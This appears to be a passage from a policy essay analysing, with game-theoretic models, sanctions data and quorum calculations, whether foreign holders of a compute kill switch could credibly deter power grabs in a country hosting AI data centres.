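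Paulson and Griffin also let the gain rise or fall at random by a fixed amount at each time step. They ran 10,000 simulations with persistence set at 0.8 and survival after use at 0.2. The best time to act was usually the last one available when the amount was small, and usually near the start when it was ten times larger. They conclude that uncertainty about future gains can explain early attacks. But they picked the best time in each simulation after seeing how the gain changed over the whole run, and a government in a crisis sees only what has happened so far, so the result is weak evidence about when a holder should act.

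### A host that chooses its own acts

All these calculations have a single decision-maker. Chance determines the stakes, and Axelrod states that the holder's choices do not affect them. This is reasonable for a general waiting to use a cracked code, but less so for a switch aimed at a power grab, because the person planning the power grab chooses how much to attempt and may know the threshold for using the switch.

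A threshold calculated from the odds of past emergencies is not a safe guide once the host has learnt it, because the usurper's best reply is to keep every step below it. Suppose that persistence is 0.8 and the holder has settled on a threshold of 16. If the usurper keeps every step at 8, the holder waits for something worse, never acts and gains nothing. But if the stakes are always 8, the holder should not wait, since Axelrod and Iliev find that when stakes are constant, the best policy is to use the resource as soon as possible. If the holder then lowers its threshold to 8, the usurper can move to steps of 4.

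Persistence and survival after use raise a similar problem. For a secret cyber weapon, both depend mostly on whether the target notices the flaw it exploits. Axelrod and Iliev could estimate persistence from web browsers, where researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of flaws over three years. The host of a kill switch knows about it from the first day and decides whether to keep it, so the browser figures don't help predict how long the switch would last.

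Timing also matters because each event in a crisis can affect the next. A coup unfolds over days, and if an election is cancelled on Monday, the stakes are more likely to be higher on Tuesday. Axelrod shows that a fixed threshold is the best rule in his type of model, but need not be in a broader class of models where events depend on earlier ones. Axelrod and Iliev concede that this dependence would matter over very short intervals.

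Game theorists have modelled the problem with two players, though mostly for secret weapons. In *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012), two rivals search for the same flaw. A weapon that exploits the flaw improves while its owner waits, but the rival may find the flaw too and make the weapon useless. In one example, the best time to attack is after five periods. In another, a player whose command structure imposes a delay loses ground quickly, and after nine periods it cannot catch up even if it is certain to find every flaw. A switch that needs a quorum could have a similar problem, since a group of governments may take longer to agree than a coup takes to succeed.

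Schramm and colleagues assume that each side knows which flaws the other has found. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and allows several rounds of moves. It finds that attacking immediately is not always best, and gives a case in which both players do better by disclosing the flaw and repairing it.

*The Cyber Alliance Game* (Benkő and Biczók, 2024) models a situation closer to a switch with several holders. A state that finds a flaw can exploit it alone or share it with its alliance for a reward. If a successful attack is worth 1 and the rival state shares what it finds, sharing is better than attacking whenever the reward exceeds the state's chance of finding the flaw first. For evenly matched states, the reward must therefore exceed one half. Allies with a common switch might likewise have to compensate an impatient member for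 holding back. But the model leaves out what the alliance does with a flaw once a member has shared it, so it cannot show when a group would act.

The closest treatment of a defender who can run out of means is *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004), in which a central power faces two challengers in turn. Treisman finds that when the power's resources are limited, fighting the first challenger can leave it so weak that the second attacks, while giving way to the first can preserve enough strength to deter the second. The standard argument that the power should fight the first to frighten the second leaves out this limit. Treisman thinks selective concessions slowed the break-up of the British Empire, and that Spain under Philip IV hastened its decline by fighting for its reputation. A switch that never survives use is an extreme case, because using it on the first challenger leaves nothing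 to threaten the second with.

Treisman's argument depends on the value of the threat itself, which Axelrod and Iliev's formula omits. In the formula, a switch that nobody ever throws is worth nothing, even if it has prevented every power grab for fifty years. Suppose that just having the switch prevents harm worth 4 a year. At a persistence of 0.8 with yearly emergencies, V becomes (5.33 + 4)/0.40 = 23.3 for a threshold of 32 and (8 + 4)/0.52 = 23.1 for a threshold of 16. The holder should now wait for an emergency worth 32, whereas before it should have acted at 16. A usurper who works this out can safely attempt a power grab worth 16, so the switch no longer prevents all the harm that the holder was saving it to prevent.

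## Can a threat the holder would rather not carry out still deter?

The timing model leaves out the usurper's choices, so this question needs a two-player game. The usurper moves first and either attempts a power grab or does nothing. If there is a grab, the holder either throws the switch or lets the grab go ahead. The game is pure theory, and the numbers below are made up to show how it works.

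The holder's decision depends on four quantities. *B* is the benefit of stopping the grab, and *q* is the chance that throwing the switch would stop it. *C* is the cost of acting, including the harm to everyone in the host country who relies on the computers. *R* is the reserve value that the holder keeps by not acting. The holder throws the switch if

qB > C + R.

The usurper gains *G* if the grab succeeds and loses *L* in a shutdown, whether or not the shutdown stops the grab. Suppose the usurper believes that the holder will act with probability *π*. Attempting the grab is then worth, on average,

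(1 − π)G + π[(1 − q)G − L] = G − π(qG + L),

and the threat deters the usurper if

π(qG + L) > G.

The game assumes that only the switch can stop the grab. To account for resistance from courts, soldiers and voters, one can treat G as the usurper's expected gain given that resistance.

### Small grabs and final grabs

Suppose a president uses government AI systems to spy on a few opponents. Stopping this is worth 10 to the holder, and the switch has an even chance of stopping it. Using the switch would bring losses of 8 and give up its reserve value of 12. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than the total loss of 8 + 12 = 20, so the holder does nothing.

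The holder would do nothing about this president even if the switch could work a hundred times, because the expected benefit of 5 is less than the cost of 8. Reserve value changes the decision only for somewhat larger grabs, those with B between 16 and 40. With the same q, C and R, a holder with a reusable switch would act whenever B was above 16, while a holder with a single-use switch would act only when B was above 40.

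Now suppose the president cancels elections and puts the AI systems of the army and police under personal command. Stopping this is worth 100 to the holder, the switch again has an even chance of working, and the holder loses 20 by acting. If the president wins, the switch is gone, because someone who rules through AI for fear that soldiers and officials might refuse to help can't safely let foreigners turn the AI off. R is therefore zero, and the holder acts because the expected gain of 50 is more than the loss of 20.

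This second case is a final grab, meaning one whose winner would remove the switch anyway. The single-use claim assumes that an unused switch lasts, but that depends on who governs the host. A holder who stays quiet during a final grab to save the switch still loses it. Being single-use therefore weakens the threat against small grabs but gives the holder no reason to hold back against final ones.

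The prospect of losing the switch may even give the holder a reason to act. Suppose a working switch would be worth 20 next year. If the holder uses it now, a lawful government has a 50 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, perhaps a 40 per cent chance of keeping the switch. Acting then preserves 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4 of future value, while waiting preserves nothing. R is −4, and the holder needs an expected benefit of only 16.

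All this requires the holder to recognise a final grab while the switch can still stop it. If the holder has let every smaller step pass, and those steps have removed the judges and generals who might have used a shutdown to restore the law, q may be very low by the time the last step comes. With B at 100 and C at 20, the holder should act only if q is above 0.2, so it may be too late to use the switch even if the final grab is worth stopping.

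A careful holder would count this danger when valuing the small grabs. If ignoring a grab worth 10 makes a final grab worth 100 more likely by 40 percentage points, stopping the small one is worth 10 plus 40, or 50. Half of 50 is 25, which is more than 20, so the holder should act after all.

### When the usurper goes ahead anyway

A threat can be completely credible and still fail to deter. Suppose the grab is worth 100 to the usurper (G), the switch has a 0.5 chance of stopping it (q), and the usurper loses another 40 whether or not it is stopped (L). The switch then reduces the usurper's expected gain by qG + L, which is 90. Even a usurper who is certain that the holder will act expects to gain 10, and goes ahead. The switch has failed as a deterrent, but it is still useful as a remedy because throwing it has an even chance of stopping the grab.

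If q rises to 0.8, qG + L is 120, and the threat deters anyone who thinks the holder is more than about 83 per cent (100/120) likely to act. Even a threat that is certain to be carried out deters only if L is greater than (1 − q)G, the amount the usurper can still expect to win despite a shutdown.

These figures leave out what happens to usurpers who fail. If a failed attempt leads to prison, and the usurper counts that as a loss of 100, a much weaker belief that the threat will be carried out is enough to deter them.

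| Chance that the switch stops the grab | Belief needed if failure brings no other penalty | Belief needed if failure also costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Certainty is not enough | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The switch therefore deters far better in a country whose courts would punish a failed coup. A leader who can expect a pardon or has already replaced the judges is closer to the case in the middle column.

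If both players knew everything, π would be either zero or one. It falls in between because the usurper has to guess the holder's costs. Suppose q is 0.8, B is 100, and the usurper thinks C is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If R is zero, the holder acts whenever C is below 80, so π is 0.80, just short of the 0.83 needed to deter. A reserve value of 12 would lower π to 0.68. If acting might save the switch, as in the example above, R is −6.4 and π is 0.86, which is enough. Reserve value can therefore decide whether a threat deters, but in this example it is much smaller than the uncertainty about costs.

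### Could the holder deal with the new ruler?

A holder might choose not to use the switch against a final grab, hoping to work with whoever wins. Governments often do business with rulers who took power unlawfully. A new ruler would want recognition, trade and more chips, and could promise to leave the switch in place in return. If the holder believes the promise, R is positive again.

The promise has to be worth a lot to change the decision. With B at 100, q at 0.5 and C at 20, the holder acts unless R is more than 30. If a working switch is worth 40, the holder would have to believe the new ruler is more than 75 per cent likely to keep the promise. If the switch is worth 20, even a completely reliable promise is not enough. And a switch is probably worth less under the new ruler than it was before, because the power grab it was meant to prevent has already succeeded.

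Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a similar promise by the United States to China. If only the United States had superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, it could become powerful enough to overthrow the Chinese government. It could promise beforehand not to, but Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind it once international pressure no longer worked. A possible exception is training the AI to refuse to overthrow the government and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. A usurper could offer to build the same kind of safeguard, but the holder would have to check it during a coup.

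A ruler who still needs the holder's chips has more reason to keep a promise, and may accept the switch as a condition of getting them. The hope of a deal therefore weakens the threat most when the holder also controls the supply of chips. The claim that the switch can be used only once is already weakest in that case.

The holder might also wait to see what the new ruler is like. Treisman summarises a model by Robert Powell in which a declining state faces a challenger whose aims it doesn't know. If the aims are limited, the state would rather make concessions. If they are unlimited, it should fight as early as possible, because it loses strategic advantage by delaying. The state learns more about the challenger's aims by waiting.

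Suppose that waiting a month would show whether the new ruler is tolerable but cut q from 0.5 to 0.25, and that stopping a tolerable ruler is worth nothing. Let *x* be the chance that the ruler is tolerable. Acting now is worth 50(1 − x) − 20. Waiting, and then acting only against a bad ruler, is worth (25 − 20)(1 − x). Acting now is better if x is below about 0.56, so a holder who thinks the ruler will probably turn out badly should act now rather than wait to find out.

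There is a better reason for restraint. If the holder throws the switch and the grab succeeds anyway, it faces a ruler whom it has just tried to bring down. Call the cost of that hostility *H*. The holder then acts only if

qB > C + R + (1 − q)H.

In the final-grab example, the holder would not act if H, the cost of facing an angry superpower, were above 60. A middle-sized country could easily put the cost that high. But the cost would be the same if the switch could work every year, so it does not depend on the switch being single-use.

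### Commitment and reputation

The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out much of the theory of such threats during the Cold War, distinguishes two kinds of threat in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A state that threatens to fight if attacked is only telling the other side what it would want to do anyway. A driver who threatens to ram a car that won't give way is threatening something no sensible driver would want to do, before or after the other driver refuses.

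A threat to answer a final grab can be of the first kind. If qB is greater than C, the holder will want to act and only has to make sure the usurper knows it. A threat to answer a small grab is of the second kind. To make it credible, the holder has to change its incentives beforehand, for instance by staking its reputation or signing a contract. In the game, this adds a penalty *K* for failing to act, and the condition for acting becomes qB + K > C + R. For the president who spies on a few opponents, K would have to exceed 15.

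Schelling argues that a threat of any size can be useful if the other side believes it, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. But a threat of very large punishment for a small offence may be too awful to believe. A threat to shut down a country's compute over one unlawful decree could have this problem.

Small threats can make a large one more believable. In Schelling's example, a government that threatens to end all foreign aid may not convince the recipient, since the break would hurt both sides. If it instead cuts the aid slightly each time the recipient misuses some, the first few cuts show that more will follow. The holder of a single-use switch can't build credibility this way, because the first demonstration would use up the switch. A holder who could throttle a few chips and then restore them might do so, if the host left the controls in place afterwards.

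Schelling adds that a state can stake its reputation only if similar issues will come up again. His examples include a state that has consistently refused to recognise governments imposed by force. If it makes that principle part of a dispute, giving way would damage the principle too, so its opponent has more reason to think it will hold out. A holder with such a record would be harder to tempt with a deal. If it had recognised the last three juntas within a month, a new junta could reasonably expect recognition too.

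Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox, published in 1978, challenges the idea that reputation can sustain a threat. As Trockel (1986) describes the game in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and one town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. The store earns 5 in a town where the rival stays out and 2 where the two share the market. A price war leaves both with nothing.

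If everyone is perfectly rational and fully informed, every rival enters and the store never fights. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the store shares. The nineteenth rival therefore knows that a price war in its own town would not change what happens in the twentieth, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Yet if fighting the first seven rivals frightened off the next nine, the store would earn at least 45, compared with 40 from sharing all twenty towns.

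In 1982, two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt is enough to restore deterrence. If rivals think there is a small chance that the store profits from price wars, a store that doesn't can still gain by fighting early to keep them unsure. Most rivals then stay out until near the end. Trockel agrees that this is more realistic, but shows that the threat can work without this doubt if each rival has to choose without seeing the store's decision.

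A single-use switch reverses the incentives in Selten's game. The chain store has a reason to fight until the last town, because later rivals are watching. The holder has a reason to hold back until the final grab, because it may need the switch later. Working backwards from the end therefore shows that the holder will use the switch in the last round whenever qB is greater than C. But it cannot use the switch in the first round to impress the same host in the second unless it has another one.

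Treisman's model, in which fighting one challenger weakens a state against the next, connects the two cases. The first fight divides what the state can win from the second challenger by α. If α is more than 2, there is no equilibrium in which fighting the first challenger deters the second. For a switch that never survives use, α is infinite. Letting the first challenge pass deters the second challenger only if it already thought the state was more likely than not to be strong. Letting a small grab pass can therefore preserve a holder's good reputation but not create one.

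A usurper also shouldn't conclude too much from that silence. In Treisman's model, even a determined state gives way when the losses from fighting would be too great, so observers who see it give way in one dispute learn little about what it would do when the stakes are different. He finds some sense in Margaret Thatcher's worry that losing the Falklands would invite challenges in Gibraltar and Belize, since the stakes there were similar. He is less persuaded by Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility everywhere depended on defeating the Sandinistas in Nicaragua.

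Treisman makes an exception for a challenger who means to destroy the other side in a single round, because giving way is then never rational. Giving way to a challenger who takes a little each time may only postpone the fight, but it can still help the state last longer. The exception applies to a holder facing a final grab, although the holder stands to lose its switch, and perhaps its security, rather than its existence as a state.

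### Threatened and imposed sanctions

Economic sanctions provide a record of threats that governments would often rather not carry out, because cutting off trade hurts both sides. If each government knows what the other will do and they can divide what they are arguing about, the target should always give in to a threat the sender would carry out, because giving in first avoids the damage. No government should then ever have to impose sanctions.

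Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested whether threats work better than sanctions. He collected 195 cases in which the United States used economic pressure over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. The target made significant concessions in 66.7 per cent of the 135 cases where the United States stopped at a threat, compared with 41.7 per cent of those where it imposed sanctions.

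| Dispute | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 | 5 of 15 |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 | 20 of 38 |

The difference for trade barriers narrowly misses statistical significance, even at the 10 per cent level. The pooled figures, however, understate the overall gap, because environmental disputes had the highest success rates and make up 38 of the 60 cases with imposed sanctions but only 38 of the 135 threats. If both groups had the same mix of disputes, the success rates would be about 71 per cent for threats and 35 per cent for imposed sanctions.

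This doesn't show that threatening is a better policy than acting, because the targets that gave in early were probably the ones that cared least, which left the stubborn ones to face sanctions. Governments also choose when to make threats, and may keep quiet when they expect to fail. Drezner notes this possibility and the opposite one, that some countries avoid offending because they expect sanctions. His result shows that counting only imposed sanctions misses many successes. An earlier collection that scholars had relied on contained only five threat-only cases out of 116.

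A larger dataset shows a smaller gap between the success rates of threats and imposed sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases, of which 567 ended with a threat and 845 led to sanctions. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 262 of the threats and 314 of the imposed sanctions succeeded, which works out to about 46 per cent and 37 per cent.

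Even that gap may be too large. The calculation counts 388 cases with no recorded outcome as failures, either because the dispute was still going on or because the researchers could not determine how it ended. These unfinished cases are probably mostly sanctions, which can continue for decades, while a threat normally counts as over after a year without further news. If success means that the target gave in at least partly, and negotiated settlements don't count, there are 384 successes, or 37.5 per cent of the cases with a known outcome.

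The way Morgan and colleagues define a threat matters more for a kill switch. American law threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism or tests a nuclear weapon, but they don't count this as a threat against every country. They record a case in their dataset only when a country breaks the rule or a government makes a specific threat. A kill switch meant to deter power grabs would be the same kind of standing threat. If it worked perfectly, no one would attempt a grab and the dataset would contain no case.

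Most of the disputes are also a poor match for a coup. Nearly half concern only trade, and the average case with a known end lasted 2.4 years. Drezner lists three reasons why bargaining can fail before sanctions begin, drawn from James Fearon's work on the causes of war. Each side may hide how determined it is, one side may be unable to make a promise that the other believes, or the disputed issue may be impossible to divide. A power grab could easily involve all three, because an election is hard to divide and a president's promise to give back emergency powers is hard to believe. Threats should therefore work less often against usurpers than against governments in disputes over matters such as fishing nets.

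The sanctions record is more encouraging for groups of holders. On the stricter measure, sanctions by several states succeeded in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for sanctions by one state. Some of this difference may also be due to selection, since governments are more likely to join an effort they expect to work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The closest argument about AI concerns rival superpowers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect others to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The attacks could begin with spying and hidden tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and finally to missiles.

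Hendrycks and colleagues consider this standoff the default situation because AI data centres are so exposed. No one can currently protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground site could take three to five times as long to build, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. To make the standoff more stable, they recommend clear warnings about how attacks would escalate, inspections to identify dangerous projects, and joint off-switches.

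A state facing a rival's superintelligence would be in much the same position as a holder facing a final grab. If it expects to be powerless afterwards, it gains nothing by saving its means of sabotage, so R is close to zero and the threat can be credible even when acting is very dangerous. But a saboteur has two advantages over a holder with a single switch. It doesn't need the target to leave a switch in place, and it can start with a small attack and follow it with a larger one, much as Schelling recommends. Throwing the switch, however, is far less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

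The critics mostly doubt the other terms in the game. Delaney divides the argument into three steps, using China as the state that feels threatened. The argument requires that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that China then does enough damage to delay the American project by at least six months, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these steps probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, which multiply to about 25 per cent for the whole argument.

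One objection is that China might hope to catch up by copying or stealing American models. It would then have something to preserve by holding back, as would a holder who could deal with a new ruler. China might also fear retaliation, which raises C, and Washington might not believe the threat, since China never carried out many of its past "final warnings". Delaney points out that there is no obvious moment when an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could add computing power so gradually that no single step provoked an attack.

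Delaney's answer to this last point would also help a holder. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew nothing would happen. In the game, a usurper facing an uncertain threshold puts π above zero even for a fairly small grab. Whether that is enough to deter the usurper depends on its gains and losses, and a usurper with much to gain may accept the risk.

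Barnett and Scher (2025), two researchers at MIRI, are less sure that such a standoff could last. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they call its stability ambiguous and the risk of war high. For it to last, rivals must be able to observe and sabotage each other's projects, yet security must be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models. Both conditions may be met while training needs many thousands of chips in one place, but they warn that this could change.

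A kill switch would remove part of this problem, because the holder would already have a way to stop the chips. But the holder would still need to know when to use it, and a secret change that makes military AI systems obey one person would be hard to notice. If a usurper thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the holder will notice too late, π cannot be higher than 0.75. If q is 0.8 and there is no other penalty for failure, π must be at least 0.83 to deter, so the threat would fall short even if the holder were certain to act on every grab it sees.

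## How could a holder make the threat believed?

A threat can fail because the usurper doubts that the holder will act, but the holder can reduce that doubt before a crisis begins. Advice on how to do so comes from theory about wars and from a few experiments. The closest real case, an American promise to keep supplying AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, is an analogy for reassuring a host but not for deterring a coup.

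### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands by creating a penalty that it will suffer only if it backs down. A leader who promises voters to defend an ally does this, because voters may punish a broken promise. Or it can sink costs by spending money now that it cannot get back, for example on mobilising troops.

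The holder of a kill switch could commit itself by announcing that it will stop the compute if the host's leader cancels an election, or by passing a law that obliges its ministers to do so. In the game between holder and usurper, K is the penalty the holder suffers for breaking such a promise. One usurper in that game thought the holder was 68 per cent likely to act, but deterrence needed 83 per cent. If the other figures stay the same, a penalty of 16 raises the likelihood to 84 per cent.

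Sunk costs don't change what the holder gains by acting, because the money is gone whether or not it acts. They can only show how much the holder cares. Suppose preventing a power grab is worth 30 to a government that cares about the host's democracy and 10 to one that doesn't. Only a government that cares would spend 20 on a permanent staff to watch the host's courts and elections, so a usurper who sees that staff can infer that the holder cares.

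In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. For the holder of a switch, the equivalent risk is having to shut down a country's compute over a case the holder would rather have let pass.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs must be paid later whatever happens, like the upkeep of an American nuclear base in Europe, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year. The yearly budget for running a switch would be an installment cost, though a later government might cut it. A government pays reducible costs at once but partly recovers them if it carries out its threat. Bomb shelters, for example, are useless in peacetime but reduce losses in a war. In Quek's experiments, high costs of all four kinds made threats more believable,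 but when costs were low, only reducible ones did.

A holder could prepare for a shutdown by moving its own hospitals and banks off data centres in the host country. This may convince a usurper more than a staff of observers would, and it also makes the holder more likely to act, because a shutdown would hurt it less. But *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* finds that bluffing becomes possible when a step both costs money and improves a government's position in a fight. A usurper might therefore suspect that the holder moved them only to look ready.

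Many governments may not want to bind themselves to carry out a threat. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War crises that states avoid doing so because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. If he is right, a usurper should expect most holders to leave themselves a way out, however firm their promises sound.

### Building credibility into the switch

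A holder could publish a list of acts that would lead to a stop. Everyone could then see when the holder had failed to act, which would make it harder to back down, and a lawful government would know what it could safely do. But outsiders would have to be able to check whether a listed act had taken place, and a careful usurper would choose acts just outside the list. A general clause covering other serious abuses would make the list harder to evade, but the host would probably dislike that clause more than anything else on it.

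*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026) proposes such a list for American cut-offs of allies. Washington could act only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. None of these is a coup, so a treaty meant to deter power grabs would have to add its own grounds, or define prohibited use to include deploying AI systems against the host's own legislators and judges.

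If licences lapse and renewal needs wide agreement, a usurper can't save the compute by dividing the holders or drawing out the talks, because a deadlock also stops the chips. This makes the threat more credible but accidents more likely. If each renewal has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing through a technical fault or a missed meeting, monthly licences fail by accident in about 6 per cent of years, weekly licences in 23 per cent and daily licences in 84 per cent. Daily licences are the ones that could interrupt a week-long coup, but to keep their yearly failure rate below 4 per cent, the chance of failure at each renewal would have to fall to about one in ten thousand.

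Under Aarne and Petrie's rule, some of the approvers could extend the current licence, which would reduce this danger. But if one signature is enough, a state friendly to the usurper could secretly keep the usurper's chips running. They suggest that each approver's signing device could number its approvals so that it could not issue two that conflict. Their fallback for chips without a current licence could permit small jobs and AI models that the approvers had already cleared as safe. Hospitals might then keep working through a stop. That would make the holder more willing to act and the host more willing to accept the switch, but the usurper could use the cleared models too. Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be very hard to build in early versions.

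Graded steps make it easier for a holder to start carrying out the threat. Chavez would normally require notice and a chance to fix the problem, then a lesser step such as throttled service or a supervised handover, and a full cut-off only as a last resort. A host should find graded steps easier to accept, because a mistaken throttle does less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

Throttling compute could also make threats against small power grabs credible. The holder would expect to lose more than it gained from a full shutdown over a president who spies on a few opponents. Suppose instead that a throttle does the holder 1 unit of harm and has a one-in-five chance of stopping the spying, which is worth 10 units to the holder. The expected benefit is 2 units, so the net gain is 1. But the throttle might also make the host remove the switch, which has a reserve value of 12 units. The throttle is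 therefore worthwhile only if the chance of removal is below about 8 per cent.

In a fast coup, advance notice mostly helps the usurper by giving them time to copy model weights onto chips that the switch doesn't cover. Chavez would allow a quicker procedure for narrowly defined emergencies. In a coup, the holder could throttle the compute immediately and hear the host's objections afterwards rather than beforehand.

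Drills would show that the switch works, and that the holder can turn the chips back on. Stopping 1 per cent of the chips at Amazon's New Carlisle site for a day would waste only about $190,000 of investment. Hospitals could find out whether their backups worked, and technicians could find faults in the renewal system before a real crisis. But the host's engineers would also learn how the chips shut down, which might help them defeat the switch. A lawful government may also worry that a drill will turn out to be real.

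A holder can commit itself most firmly by giving the decision to someone else or to a machine. Schelling thought that the most credible threat leaves "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". As Reiter recounts, Schelling advised on *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which a computer is set to destroy humanity automatically if an enemy attacks. An automatic kill switch would need some signal of a coup, such as the legislature failing to meet. But a flood could also keep the legislature from meeting and set off the switch by mistake, and a usurper could hold a sham session to avoid triggering it.

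A less drastic choice would be to let a court decide whether one of the published grounds existed. If it ruled that one did, the licences would lapse unless most of the holders voted to renew them. The holders could still back out, but only by overruling the judges in public. This arrangement would weaken the threat a little and make false alarms much less likely. A host would be more willing to accept a court that included judges of its own choosing. Those judges would need fixed terms and would have to sit abroad so that a usurper could not replace them.

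Courts are slow, so one judge might need the power to order a stop lasting a few days while the others hear the case. A technical body could decide some questions faster, such as whether soldiers have entered a data centre or someone has altered a model, but not whether a decree is lawful.

### One holder or a quorum

Suppose there are *n* holders, and each decides to act with probability *p*, independently of the rest. If any one of them can stop the compute, the chance of a stop is

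1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *k* of them must agree, it is

Σ n!/(j!(n − j)!) × pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs from j = k to j = n.

The table applies this to eight allies, assuming that each has a 50 per cent chance of acting against a real power grab and, in a quiet year, a 5 per cent chance of wanting a stop for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute.

| Allies who must agree | Chance of stopping the compute in a real power grab | Chance of a wrongful stop in a quiet year |
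|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 34% |
| 2 | 96% | 6% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 64% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 36% | 0.002% |

If any ally can act alone, a power grab will almost certainly trigger a stop, but the host can also expect a wrongful stop about every three years, which no government would accept. A quorum of five almost rules out abuse, but it gives a usurper a better than even chance of avoiding a stop. A quorum of two or three looks far better than one or five.

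Real governments would not decide independently, because the allies would share intelligence, read the same news and watch one another. Suppose that half of all power grabs are obvious and each ally acts against them with probability 0.9, while the other half are unclear and each acts with probability 0.1. Each ally still acts half the time, but the chance of a stop is now 78 per cent if one ally is enough, 52 per cent if three must agree and 50 per cent if five must. Adding holders helps much less when they all miss the same signs.

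A quorum also gives less protection against shared mistakes. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a forged intelligence report that would convince each ally with probability 0.9, even a quorum of five would wrongly stop the compute in about 2 per cent of years, roughly a thousand times the figure in the table.

Holders may also leave the job to someone else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that stopping a power grab is worth 100 to every ally, but whoever throws the switch pays a cost of 40. A sole holder would certainly act. With several, each is willing to leave its choice to chance only if acting and waiting are equally good, which requires

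100 × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 40.

With two holders, each acts with probability *p* = 0.6, and the chance that at least one acts is 84 per cent. With eight, *p* falls to 0.12 and the chance that at least one acts falls to 65 per cent. Giving more countries a switch can therefore make its use less likely, even when any one of them could act alone. A quorum helps with this problem because several governments share the blame and no ally can assume that the others will act without it.

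A usurper would try to buy off or frighten some of the holders. If any one of eight allies can act, the usurper has to win over all eight. If five must agree, winning over four is enough to prevent action. Requiring more holders to agree makes abuse harder, but it also means the usurper has fewer of them to persuade.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a voting majority could act together against one state, for instance by throttling a type of chip it relies on until it agrees to share its technology. They add that some might welcome this ability as a check on concentrated power, and that states might agree to it if they were unsure which of them would be the target. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would have little doubt about which state would be the target, because it would host half of the compute and hold most of the votes.

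A treaty could combine the two rules. Any ally might be able to pause the compute for two days once a year, while a longer stop would require three allies. One ally could then interrupt a coup while the others decided what to do, and an ally that abused the power could do only limited damage. Eight allies acting in turn could still pause the compute for 16 days in a row, so the host might insist on a lower combined limit.

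### Assuring a host that behaves

A threat deters only if the host believes that its compute will keep running if it behaves. Suppose a usurper would gain 100 from a successful grab and lose 40 in any shutdown. The switch has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the grab, and the usurper thinks the holder is 86 per cent likely to use it. Attempting the grab is then worth −3.2 on average, so the usurper does nothing. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that the holder will shut down the compute without any grab, doing nothing is worth −4. The usurper then attempts the grab, because restraint no longer guarantees that the compute will keep running.

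Lawful governments need this assurance even more, because they decide whether to install the switch. Chavez argues that Washington cannot credibly promise allies never to cut them off, but can promise to follow rules. At present, it can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice". The rules would require grounds and notice for a cut-off. Washington would also have to state which legal authority it was using, so that it could not present the cut-off as a company's own decision, and choose the narrowest measure that met the concern. Health care and other essential public services would keep running even during a full cut-off. Only allies and trusted partners that kept their own security commitments would get these protections.

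Chavez would test the rules in deals under an American programme for exporting AI and later write them into law. The laws that allow cut-offs are permanent, but a president can revoke an executive promise of restraint overnight. The allies in MacAskill's plan would have the same problem, and eight parliaments might have to pass matching laws before an American government could rely on those allies.

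The American promise to the Emirates shows how far such assurances have developed. The *US Department of Commerce's UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes joint commitments under which the two governments agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI. After a meeting in March 2026, the United States reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Officials called the promise "ironclad", Chavez reports. In return, the Emirati company G42 lets its American partners continuously track the chips' location, according to the UAE Embassy, which says advanced chips arrived in May.

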